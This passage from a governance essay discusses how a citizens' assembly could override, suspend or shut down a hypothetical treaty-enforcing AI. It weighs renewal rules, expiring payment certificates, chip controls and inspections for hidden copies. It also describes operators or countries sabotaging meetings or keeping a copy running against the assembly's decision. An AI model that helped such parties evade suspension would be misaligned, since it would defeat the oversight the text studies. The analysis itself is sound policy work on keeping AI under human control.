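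The two rules also give different parties a reason to sabotage the assembly. Under override, the AI's operator benefits if the members never meet. Under renewal, a country that wants to escape its fines could try to keep enough members away to prevent a 60-vote majority. An automatic two-month extension would give organisers time to replace missing members, and allowing only one would stop the operator from using extensions to keep the AI in office.

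The best arrangement for the treaty AI is probably to let the assembly override it at any time to make corrections, and to require renewal of its whole mandate every five years. The assembly could then deal with a fault soon after it was discovered, and the AI would still need periodic consent. An AI that people could not safely lose for even a day should have a tested replacement before it is made subject to a renewal rule.

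### Who has to obey?

After a vote to suspend the treaty AI, the assembly depends on the operator's engineers, the owners of the data centres, the governments that the AI fines and perhaps a court.

Those the AI acts upon may be easier to rely on than its operator. If the treaty says that a fine issued during a suspension is void, a country can refuse to pay it. The suspension then works even if the AI's computers are still running, because countries that owe fines have a strong reason to obey the assembly. By contrast, governments that received money from an AI would want the payments to continue.

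Payments could also depend on permission that expires. Suppose banks may process the AI's fines only with a monthly certificate, which needs signatures from three of five institutions in different countries. To enforce a suspension, at least three of the five would have to withhold their signatures. If each has an independent 80% chance of obeying the assembly, at least three will do so about 94% of the time, compared with 80% for a single operator. The chance would be lower if one government could pressure all five.

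One Project proposes enforcing assemblies' decisions mostly through existing governments, using controls on chips, regulation, taxes, public ownership stakes in AI companies, lawsuits and local agreements. It doesn't think any one of these is enough by itself. The plan needs cooperation mainly from the democracies that control the supply of advanced chips, and could go ahead without China. Those democracies could make it harder for a rebellious operator to get new chips, but that wouldn't stop the computers the operator already has.

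The country where those computers are would have great influence over whether anyone obeyed the assembly. The United States holds roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union about 5%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). With seats in proportion to population, Americans would have about four members in an assembly of 100. If they lost a vote, enforcing the result could still depend on American courts and police. The treaty countries could require the AI to run on computers in several smaller countries, although one of those might also refuse to enforce a decision.

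Recent events don't suggest that the two largest powers would readily obey. When Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development in September 2026, President Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated and China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering, according to Eunews. This is weak evidence about the treaty AI, because neither government had signed anything obliging it to listen.

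A government that did obey would also want proof that others had. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an international agreement to halt the development of dangerously capable AI. It centres on a coalition led by the United States and China and relies on verification because the parties don't trust one another. Ending the treaty AI worldwide would require some of the same measures, including inspectors who could look for copies. Each government could then switch off its own copy without fearing that a rival had secretly kept one, which is the assurance that cooperation in a stag hunt requires.

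If a powerful country refused to switch off its copy of the AI, the others could stop recognising that copy's decisions and exclude the country from the treaty's benefits. They could also withhold chips, if they controlled any that the country needed. These measures would end the AI's authority over everyone else, but the copy would keep running and people in that country would still live under its decisions.
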